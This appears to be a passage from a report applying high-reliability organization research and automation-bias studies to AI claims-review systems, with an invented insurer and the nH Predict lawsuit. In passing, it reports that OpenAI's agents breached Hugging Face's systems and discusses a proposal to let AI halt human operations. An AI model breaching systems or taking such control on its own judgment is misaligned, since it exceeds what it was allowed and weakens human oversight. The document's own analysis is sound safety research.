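Preoccupation with failure means treating every small error or near miss as information about the whole operation. On the Carl Vinson, a seaman once reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the planes already in the air to bases on land, and the crew searched until they found the tool. The next day the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony on deck, which would have meant little if flights had continued during the search.

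Suppose a reviewer at the invented insurer catches a wrong denial an hour before the letter goes out. Most firms would count that as a success because the customer got the right answer, but an aircraft carrier crew would count it as a failure that happened to do no harm, and would want to know how many similar letters had already gone out. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, the insurer can roughly estimate that they miss three for every two they catch.

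High-reliability organizations also take an absence of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough, according to Dietterich. They have good reason to, because a small sample can easily miss errors. If 5% of the insurer's claims are wrong and it rechecks 30 random claims a month, it will find no errors in about one month out of five. As a rule of thumb, if n random checks find no errors, you can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean checks therefore rule out a rate above about 10%, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. A manager who wants to cut review staff because no errors have turned up lately should first find out how many claims were checked.

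Deference to expertise bears most directly on dissent. The 1999 list by Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld had "under-specification of structures" in its place, meaning that the organization leaves some lines of authority loose so that a problem can reach someone who understands it. The organization tells everyone about an anomaly instead of sending the news up a fixed reporting path, in the hope that somebody will recognize it.

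The principle of deferring to expertise is easy to get wrong, because senior people are often experts too. Some airline accidents happened because the captain was making a mistake and the rest of the crew, who were in a sense deferring to expertise, were too timid to point it out. The relevant expertise is knowledge of the case at hand, and a junior person may have more of it.

With an AI decision system, the expertise may be split between the insurer's reviewers and the supplier's engineers. Treating the model as the expert would be automation bias, though it is tempting because the model has processed more claims than any reviewer ever will.

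The insurer could start by letting its ten best reviewers change decisions without a manager's approval. Suppose they handle a quarter of the claims and raise 25 of the 100 sound objections each month. All 25 would then take effect instead of about six, and corrected errors would rise from 25 to about 44 a month. If these reviewers wrongly dispute only 0.2% of correct results, they would also create about five new errors. The insurer should choose the ten by comparing their past objections with later audits rather than by seniority, which would bring the hierarchy back.

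Reluctance to simplify means avoiding treating a strange event as a familiar one. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after foam struck it during liftoff. Senior NASA managers had dismissed the strike by grouping it with many earlier debris strikes, according to *High reliability organizations*, a blog post about this research. To guard against such mistakes, high-reliability organizations rotate people between jobs, hire from varied backgrounds and hold frequent adversarial reviews.

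At the insurer, the familiar heading might be a box marked "reviewer judgment" on the form for disputing a decision. Suppose again that 80 of the 500 monthly errors are of one kind. If reviewers notice 40% of them and record the treatment involved, a shared log will contain 32 similar cases a month, even though the average reviewer notices fewer than one. If reviewers only tick "reviewer judgment", nobody will see anything unusual in the log.

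Sensitivity to operations requires a small group of people who always know what is going on and constantly check whether the system's behavior follows from its known inputs. The insurer could assign two or three people to watch approvals and denials by type of claim every day. If denials for physical therapy jump from 8% to 14% the morning after the supplier updates the model, they should have to find out why. A quarterly average might hide the jump.

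Commitment to resilience means practicing for surprises, including by forming teams at short notice. The insurer could practice working without the model. Its 40 reviewers work a total of 6,000 hours a month. If a claim takes 90 minutes by hand, they can settle 4,000 of the month's 10,000 claims, or 2,000 if the insurer has halved the staff. A manager who hears that the model is badly wrong may believe it and still refuse to switch the model off, because with half the staff the firm would fall 8,000 claims behind in a month. Cutting reviewers therefore also makes it harder for the firm to act on some objections, even when managers believe them.

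### Conditions that are hard to copy

The organizations in the Berkeley studies had advantages that had little to do with their culture. One of the defining criteria in Rochlin's 1993 list, which Roberts reproduces, is that outsiders notice and criticize any decline in safety or service almost immediately. Another is a reluctance to learn by trial and error, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial."

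| Condition | Carriers, air traffic control and Diablo Canyon in the 1980s | The invented insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible catastrophe | Everyone would know about a collision or a meltdown | A customer may never learn that a denial was wrong |
| Well-understood technology | Engineers could list many likely failures in advance | Nobody can list in advance which claims a learned model will get wrong |
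| Steady funding | Taxes, or electricity rates that a state regulator approved | A review budget that managers can cut at any time |
| Close outside scrutiny | Military command, federal inspectors, an anxious public | A state insurance department that sees few individual decisions |
| No market rivals | Nobody else ran the service in the same place | A rival that settles claims in two days |

Visibility is probably the most important of these, because it makes the others easier to get. For example, a public that can see crashes will pay to prevent them. The insurer can create some visibility by sending the results of random rechecks to the board. The board could also protect the review budget by setting a minimum number of minutes per claim, which managers could not reduce without its consent.

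Protection from competition seems less essential. American airlines have competed hard since 1978, and Rose found no rise in accident risk after that year. But airline crashes are public, and every carrier must follow the same federal safety rules, so an airline can't gain much by skipping safety measures its rivals have to take. By contrast, an insurer that spends 18 minutes on each claim instead of 36 saves money right away.

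The difference in technology is harder to make up for. A power plant's checklist works because people know most of what can go wrong with a pump. A checklist for a learned model covers only the failures somebody has already thought of, which is one reason the insurer needs reviewers who can raise problems that aren't on it.

Roberts also notes that the Berkeley group studied parts of organizations, such as a flight deck, and that researchers still know too little about organizations that help other organizations fail. An insurer that depends on a supplier's model is exposed to this kind of failure.

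### The argument that accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. He described these systems as complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which he blamed on the system rather than the operators.

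Perrow thought complex, tightly coupled systems put impossible demands on an organization. The people on the spot need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but tight coupling leaves no time to improvise and requires everyone to follow strict central procedures.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's view with the high-reliability view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability view. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. The alarm system was a safety measure, but at a base in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take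 off in jets armed with nuclear weapons until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan also argued that organizations hide their errors. People who report mistakes risk blame, and commanders want to protect their units' reputations, so the organization learns less than it should and outsiders see a cleaner record than the true one.

The high-reliability researchers have a good answer to Perrow's point about impossible demands. They saw organizations use different lines of authority in normal, busy and emergency periods, so an organization can have central control at some times and local improvisation at others. La Porte replied that the group had never promised an end to accidents and was only trying to explain unusually good performance. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features of accidents as Perrow but is more confident that better engineering and organization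 can help.

Safety records can't settle the dispute. By the 3/n rule, 30 years without a serious accident at a plant show only that the yearly chance of one is probably below 10%. Diablo Canyon's record was much shorter, since the plant began commercial operation in 1985, around the time the researchers started.

For the insurer, Sagan's argument is more worrying than Perrow's. Claims work is loosely coupled, because a wrong denial doesn't cause others and the insurer can reverse it. The insurer can loosen the coupling further by trying each new version of the model on a few claims first. If an update doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, using it on all 10,000 of a month's claims adds 500 errors, while using it on 5% of them adds 25. But managers whose bonuses depend on the model have a strong incentive to classify its errors as something else, so somebody outside their department should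 keep the error records.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have worked hard to adopt the five principles, but PSNet notes that few studies report any effect on patients. One regional health system in Canada reported fewer falls, pressure injuries and infections a year after it adopted a five-point plan. Hospitals that encouraged nurses and other frontline staff to recommend organizational changes also had fewer medication errors and falls. That is some support for encouraging employees to speak up, but it is only a correlation, and a well-run hospital might both invite recommendations and have fewer errors and falls.

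Some children's hospitals have published larger improvements. Cincinnati Children's trained its staff to prevent errors, changed how it analyzed their causes and reorganized its safety management. It reported in 2012 that serious safety events had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, reported in 2013 that its rate had fallen from 1.15 to 0.19, and that deaths had fallen from 1.0% to 0.75% of patients. Genesis Health System, which is based in Iowa and serves five hospitals, reported that its serious safety events dropped to zero over nine years.

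The hospitals counted their own safety events, so a falling count could mean safer care or just fewer reports. Genesis defined a serious safety event as a departure from the standard of care that did a patient more than minor harm, and its own risk specialists decided which reports to send for investigation. The US health department's inspector general found that hospitals fail to record about half of the harm they do. The drop in deaths at Nationwide is more convincing, because a hospital can't easily reclassify a death.

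None of these results came from comparing the hospital with similar ones that changed nothing. Researchers did make that comparison for the Safer Patients Initiative, a British program that worked on leadership and safety culture as well as clinical routines, although it did not follow Weick and Sutcliffe's list. For its second phase, they compared nine English hospitals in the program with nine matched hospitals outside it. Many aspects of care improved in the program's hospitals, which alone would have suggested that it worked, but they also improved in the other nine, and the 2011 evaluation found no additional effect of the program.

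So the hospital evidence gives a firm some reason to try these principles but little reason to expect a particular result. An insurer could learn more than most hospitals have by introducing the changes in car claims six months before home claims, having a separate team recheck random decisions in both departments, and seeing whether the error rates diverge. It should allow a few years, given how long Genesis took.

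### How nuclear companies came to inspect one another

Competing firms usually have no reason to help a rival become safer. American nuclear companies found one after Three Mile Island, when it became obvious that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*.

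In an invented example, 50 companies run reactors, and one of them could spend $5 million to lower its chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost that company $200 million, the spending saves it $2 million on average, less than it costs. But if an accident would also cost each of the other 49 companies $100 million, because regulators would restrict plants everywhere, the spending saves the industry $51 million on average. The other 49 therefore have a strong interest in making the first one spend the money. Federal law increases that interest by requiring every company with a reactor to contribute when an accident costs more than the plant owner's insurance covers, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

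US nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, so these inspectors know the work and don't report to the managers they question. The teams visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can then compare their plants with everyone else's.

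The grades also affect a company's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the companies own, considers them when it sets its rates. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO. Responding to a control-room operator's warning may take a manager time and money, but a bad grade is expensive too. An insurer's board could copy this on a small scale by tying part of the claims department's budget or bonuses to what outside reviewers find.

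INPO's criticism did not always work at first. In 1987 federal regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant for years, but its managers had not fixed the problems. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism to the top of the company, whose two most senior executives left soon afterward.

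Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer in the decades after INPO began, but federal regulation became stricter at the same time, so it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. Peer inspection also misses things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Both INPO and the federal regulator had been inspecting the plant for years.

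For most of INPO's early history, its members were regional monopolies, which made it easier for them to share information. From the late 1990s, nearly half of American reactors moved into competitive electricity markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at those reactors did not get worse and on some measures improved. A likely reason is that safety problems shut reactors down, and a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The inspections and the shared liability also stayed in place.

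Health insurers would find INPO harder to copy than AI developers would. If one insurer's model wrongly denies thousands of claims, its rivals may gain customers. But a disaster at one AI developer, if the publicity were bad enough, might lead to restrictions on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear companies. To copy INPO, AI developers would also have to let their competitors' staff look closely at how they work.

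### Running AI more like a nuclear plant

Dietterich's earliest proposal, from 2018, is to design the software itself on high-reliability principles. It should monitor its own behavior and that of the people around it for anomalies, combine several different models so that one model's mistake doesn't decide the outcome, and pass problems to the person best able to handle them. The insurer could run a second model alongside the first and send a reviewer every claim on which they disagree. This would help less if both models were trained on the same past decisions, because they might make the same errors.

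Dietterich also argued that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. His example was face recognition by the police in South Wales. Over 15 public events, it led them to 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. He thought the police could manage this with careful procedures, such as having a person check each alarm. An American officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, would have no time to check the match or hear an objection to it, even though the software would be no worse. The same test would rule out a claims system whose reviewers have too little time to disagree with it.

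His most ambitious proposal is that AI should monitor the human organization for complacency, overconfidence, "bullheadedness" and similar faults, and have the power to halt operations when it detects them. This could help where a whole team has stopped paying attention, but it could also endanger dissent. A reviewer who keeps raising the same complaint after three refusals and the manager who keeps refusing it both look bullheaded. A firm that lets software judge which of them is the problem needs a way to dispute that judgment too.

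People who follow AI safety disagree about whether high-reliability practices would transfer to AI companies. Skeptics in online discussions point out that aviation and medicine can use checklists because people there understand the work well, which is mostly untrue of AI research. They expect companies to adopt expensive practices that don't fit, carry them out for show and gradually learn to ignore them. Some skeptics still think a culture of reporting errors without fear of blame would transfer. Others add that aircraft carriers and power plants repeat roughly the same task and get quick feedback on their mistakes, and that designing new aircraft may be a better model for AI research than operating aircraft day to day.

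This objection is stronger for companies that develop new AI models than for those that use them. The invented insurer makes the same kind of decision 10,000 times a month and can check any of them afterward, so its work is more like a hospital's than a research laboratory's. A developer, by contrast, may be about to train a system unlike any it has built before. Some AI systems also act quickly on their own, which makes them much more tightly coupled than a claims office, so an employee's objection that takes two days to reach a manager may arrive too late.

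In October 2026 David Robinson argued in The Atlantic that leading AI companies should work much more like nuclear plants. He had just left OpenAI, where he had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's account of the essay, quotes him as saying that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

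Under Rochlin's criteria, a high-reliability organization avoids trial and error, so the company Robinson described would not qualify. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he blamed the recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error could not cause a disaster. He also wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. This is only one employee's recollection, but OpenAI could easily check it, and hiring such people would be among the cheaper practices to copy.

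OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring of models during training. It also said it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives recent evidence of this, noting that the company had shelved the launch of a model that week after it failed internal safety tests. But Robinson was also criticizing how the company worked before a model reached that stage, so it could stop an unsafe launch and still have the broader problem he described.

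Robinson did not think AI companies would make these changes on their own. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had a chance to consider big changes, and he concluded that much of the incentive for safety must come from outside the company. Bot Mutiny reports that AI executives signed a nonbinding pledge that same week to adopt more safety controls. The nuclear companies' arrangement had more force because a plant with a bad inspection paid more for insurance, and its competitors knew they might have to help pay for its accidents.

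## Keeping reviewers able to spot and overrule wrong outputs

Reviewers at the hypothetical insurer notice 40% of the model's errors. That figure could fall even if the insurer kept the same reviewers and training. Reviewers are also sometimes wrong when they disagree with the model, so the insurer needs to know how accurate their corrections are before it decides which reviewers may overrule which outputs.

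### How reviewers stop noticing errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by signing a denial the model should not have recommended. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Some omissions start in the software. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out a hazard they would otherwise report because their instructions focus on something else. It argues that a clinician who trusts such a model is unlikely to find the hazard alone.

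Most experiments measure errors of commission. In a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half saw correct suggestions and scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. The other half saw deliberate mistakes in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The training evidently did not protect them. However, no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

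A cleaner measure is how often someone who first judged a case correctly switches to the software's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes this measure from earlier research. Rosbach and colleagues found in 2024 that 28 pathology experts did this in 7% of cases when estimating the share of tumor cells in tissue images. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that people dropped their own identification to follow wrong AI advice at rates between 3.9% and 9.0%, depending on the group.

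The rates may be higher in a claims office. Everyone in those two experiments had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a claims reviewer usually opens a file with the recommendation already at the top.

Among the studies that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts doing their usual kind of work. That is encouraging for a firm with experienced reviewers, but reviewers on a daily quota also want to finish quickly.

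The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers correct wrong outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with favorable views of AI also corrected fewer. At the insurer, accepting a recommendation takes one click, while writing up an objection takes half an hour.

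Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. So if the insurer's supplier improves the model, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and detection falls from 40% to 25%. Reviewers then miss 75 errors a month instead of 300, so customers are still much better off. But reviewers also catch only 25 errors instead of 200, and a manager may conclude that the reviewers are no longer worth their salaries.

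Some experiments found that time pressure made automation bias worse and others did not, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. Reviewers still need enough time to read the file. One NaviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman that a list of 27 patients had grown to 40 during one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that cuts the time for each patient from 89 minutes to 60, including calls, meetings and paperwork. The case manager said it was impossible to do everything correctly at that pace.

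People can also lose the skill that lets them spot errors. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away an operator's daily practice but still relies on that operator to step in when something goes wrong.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6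 to 10.5).

If a loss of skill caused the whole drop, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But the researchers did not randomly assign the periods, so the patients might have differed, or something else might have changed at the centers. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have stopped searching as hard once they got used to having help, which would be easier to reverse.

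### Judging first, lighter caseloads and practice

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites this as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs that reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* and found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. An insurer that chooses its review screen based on reviewers' preferences may therefore pick one that is less effective at reducing over-reliance.

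Judging first is also slow. At 90 minutes each, settling all 10,000 claims by hand would take 15,000 hours a month, and the insurer's reviewers have only 6,000. They could do it for a random 1,000 claims, which would take 1,500 hours and leave 30 minutes for each of the others, compared with 36 now. Doing it for 2,000 would leave about 22 minutes each for the rest.

Limits on caseload are simpler and easy for a board to check. They help when reviewers don't have time to read the file, but extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped checking. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both beginners and experts are prone to automation bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A caseload limit will probably do more if the insurer also shortens the objection form so that it takes a couple of minutes to fill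 in instead of half an hour.

Practicing without the system can help reviewers keep their skills, but it matters which skills they practice. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots were a little rusty at handling the controls but mostly competent. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. Similarly, a reviewer who settles a few routine claims by hand each month may stay competent at those but lose the judgment needed for unusual claims.

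The insurer should start with the random sample of 1,000 claims. Each reviewer would judge 25 of them a month without seeing the model's answer, which would provide regular practice on a realistic mix of cases. The decisions would also give the insurer an independent check on the model. Lighter caseloads are worth adding if reviewers miss the kinds of errors on the other 9,000 claims that they catch in the sample.

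Firms often try to help reviewers by having the model explain its outputs. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the whole task. A reviewer could quickly check a denied claim using links to the policy sentence and the medical record page that the model relied on, but probably not using a fluent paragraph about why the denial is reasonable.

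### Measuring what reviewers catch

Airport security agencies test screeners with software that inserts pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. The insurer could test its reviewers the same way, by attaching wrong recommendations to old claims whose correct outcomes it knows and putting those claims in the reviewers' queue. It would have to remove them before anyone sent a letter or a payment.

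If reviewers catch a share p of n planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the interval for their true catch rate runs from about 30% to 50%. That is enough to show that they miss at least half of the errors, but not to show a modest decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, the insurer would need about 360 planted errors in each period it compares. It can't rank individual reviewers this way, because one who catches four of nine planted errors could have a true rate between about 14% and 79%.

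Planting many errors also changes what the insurer is measuring. If it planted all 360 in one month, the share of wrong recommendations in the queue would rise from 5% to about 8%, and reviewers would probably become more alert, as the people in Wolfe's experiment did. Spreading them over three months would keep the share near 6%. The more serious limitation is that the insurer can plant only errors that somebody has already thought of.

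A second method uses real errors. Reviewers check 1,000 claims and find 20 errors. An independent audit of the same claims finds 25, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The audit gives a sample of 25 real errors, of which the reviewers caught 10, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all the errors and found 20, there must be about 50. In general,

estimated errors = (found by reviewers × found by audit) / found by both

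Ecologists use the same formula to estimate fish populations, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. Here the two checks found 35 different errors between them, so about 15 remain undetected. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65.

The formula assumes that an error the reviewers miss is no harder for the auditors to find than one the reviewers catch. Suppose the same 1,000 claims contain another 30 errors that neither group can see, because the deciding fact is in a doctor's notes that were never added to the file. The estimate is still 50 errors, but the true total is 80, and the reviewers caught 25% of them rather than 40%.

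The estimate is also too low if some errors are easier to catch than others. With 30 easy errors that each check catches 80% of the time, and 30 hard ones that each check catches 10% of the time, each check finds 27. About 19 or 20 are on both lists, so the formula gives roughly 37 errors instead of 60.

The insurer can reduce this problem by making the two checks as different as possible. The auditors should not see the model's recommendation or the reviewers' decision, and for some claims they should phone the patient's doctor instead of reading the same file again. Even with good auditors, the insurer should treat the result as a minimum.

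Appeals are an unreliable measure of a system's error rate because customers choose which decisions to appeal. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate to a lawsuit. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. From the appeals alone, we can't tell whether the true error rate is far below 90% or high enough to be a scandal.

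### nH Predict and the 1% target

The dispute over nH Predict is largely about whether NaviHealth's staff could depart from the algorithm in practice. Under the 1% target that Ross and Herman reported for 2023, a case manager whose ten patients had a total of 100 predicted days could exceed that total by only one day. If one patient needed ten more days than predicted, the other nine would have to leave a total of nine days early for the case manager to meet the target.

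A case manager who made perfect decisions would still often miss such a target. Suppose the case manager handles 400 patients a year, the algorithm predicts 15 days for each, and the predictions are right on average. If the time patients actually need has a standard deviation of eight days, the yearly total will by chance exceed the prediction by more than 1% in about one year out of three. A supervisor who investigates every miss would spend a lot of time reviewing correct decisions.

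Former employees also told Ross and Herman that managers questioned whether staff needed retraining if they repeatedly tried to extend care. One training document suggested how to reply to nurses who argued that a patient was not safe to leave. The reply was that the algorithm had already compared the patient with similar people, so "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if the case manager is free to accept a good answer.

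UnitedHealth Group gave a different account in its February 2026 court filing, saying that care coordinators, its term for these case managers, can approve further care themselves but cannot deny it. When they cannot tell whether care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the algorithm to plan for the patient's needs after discharge and to help choose review dates, though the company says they set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. In the former case managers' account, the physicians made the final decision either way.

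Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the company's account. Records that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2019 a NaviHealth physician cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman no longer qualified for nursing home care. A federal judge later called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative". Her insurer was another NaviHealth customer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth, so the case is weak evidence of what NaviHealth's physicians do now.

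The algorithm could also affect decisions even if no physician sees its prediction. If the prediction helps set the review date, a patient with a short predicted stay faces a possible denial sooner and perhaps more often. One way to test for this would be to compare predicted and actual stays. Recovery times vary a lot, so if payment regularly stopped on or just after the predicted day, the prediction was probably driving the decision.

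In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims in the patients' 2023 lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to continue. The court will consider whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions, and may never have to decide whether nH Predict was accurate.

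The March 9 *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over records directly relevant to dissent, including the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and physicians back to November 2017, and the work of its internal AI Review Board on nH Predict. The court did not require it to disclose the algorithm's source code or data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is consistent with the plaintiffs' allegations, but it could also mean that the company had previously paid for a lot of unnecessary care.

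In May 2026 the District Court gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Both dates will probably slip, because on September 1 the court moved one of the plaintiffs' earlier deadlines to October and asked both sides to propose extensions to the others.

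It also let UnitedHealth add a new defense. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for plans that promised review by people. UnitedHealth is relying on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. No court has ruled yet on whether the company used the algorithm to deny care.

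### When overruling the model makes things worse

Many studies have found that people make decisions worse when they overrule software more often, so the nH Predict case alone doesn't show that reviewers should do so.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and people hired with its help stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. Workers hired by the managers who did this most left sooner, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those managers had been using good information that the test lacked.

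Bail judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City cases to compare judges with an algorithm that predicts which defendants will fail to appear or commit another crime. In a simulation, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study did not test overrides.

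Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject. The weaker judges seemed to overreact to striking details of a case.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, a person and a model working together performed worse than the better of the two working alone.

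A defender of strict limits on overrides can also argue that software at least treats identical cases identically, while an override lets a manager's prejudices back into the decision. If the model is better than the reviewers, every departure from it needs a good reason, and a feeling about a particular case isn't one. On this view, NaviHealth was reasonable to want staff to follow predictions closely, and its mistake, if it made one, was to use a poor model or the wrong objective.

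Much of this case is right, but it depends on reviewers having no useful information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard exception in the 1950s: a formula might predict very accurately whether a professor will go to the movies tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The 10% of judges who beat the bail algorithm were more likely to use relevant information it did not have. In Vaccaro's review, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI on their own. A patient's continuing need for an antibiotic drip is similar to the broken leg, because it is a plain fact that Medicare's rules treat as important.

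Firms also can't assume that people will keep following a good model just because managers tell them to. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and then drifted back toward their old habits.

The insurer can find out which side is right about its own reviewers. Suppose it lets them overrule the model on their own, each claim has two possible outcomes, and they overrule 400 of the month's 10,000 decisions. If 55% of the overrides are right, they fix 220 errors and create 180, so the total number of errors falls from 500 to 460. If 45% are right, they fix 180 and create 220, so the total rises to 540.

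Reviewers who are right 45% of the time when they overrule the model make the results worse, even though they do nine times better than chance. Only 5% of the model's decisions are wrong, so someone who overruled claims at random would be right about 5% of the time.

An override rule that reduces errors can therefore start adding them when the model improves. In the 55% case, the reviewers correct 44% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverse 1.9% of correct ones. If a new version of the model makes only 200 errors a month, equally skilled reviewers will fix 88 of them and create about 186 new ones, so customers will receive nearly 300 wrong decisions instead of 200. The insurer should remeasure its overrides after every major update.

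Even if auditors recheck all 400 overrides in a month and find that 55% were right, the confidence interval runs from about 50% to 60%, which barely rules out the possibility that overrides are right only half the time. The insurer will need several months of data to measure the accuracy of overrides reliably, and longer to identify the reviewers whose overrides are good enough to take effect without approval.

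### Unequal harms and override targets

Counting errors treats a wrongly denied claim and a wrongly paid one as equally bad. Suppose a wrong denial does $5,000 of harm, because the patient goes without care or borrows to pay for it, and a wrong payment costs $1,000. If all 400 overrides turn denials into payments and only 45% are right, they prevent $900,000 of harm and cause $220,000. The overrides are clearly worth having, even though they add 40 errors.

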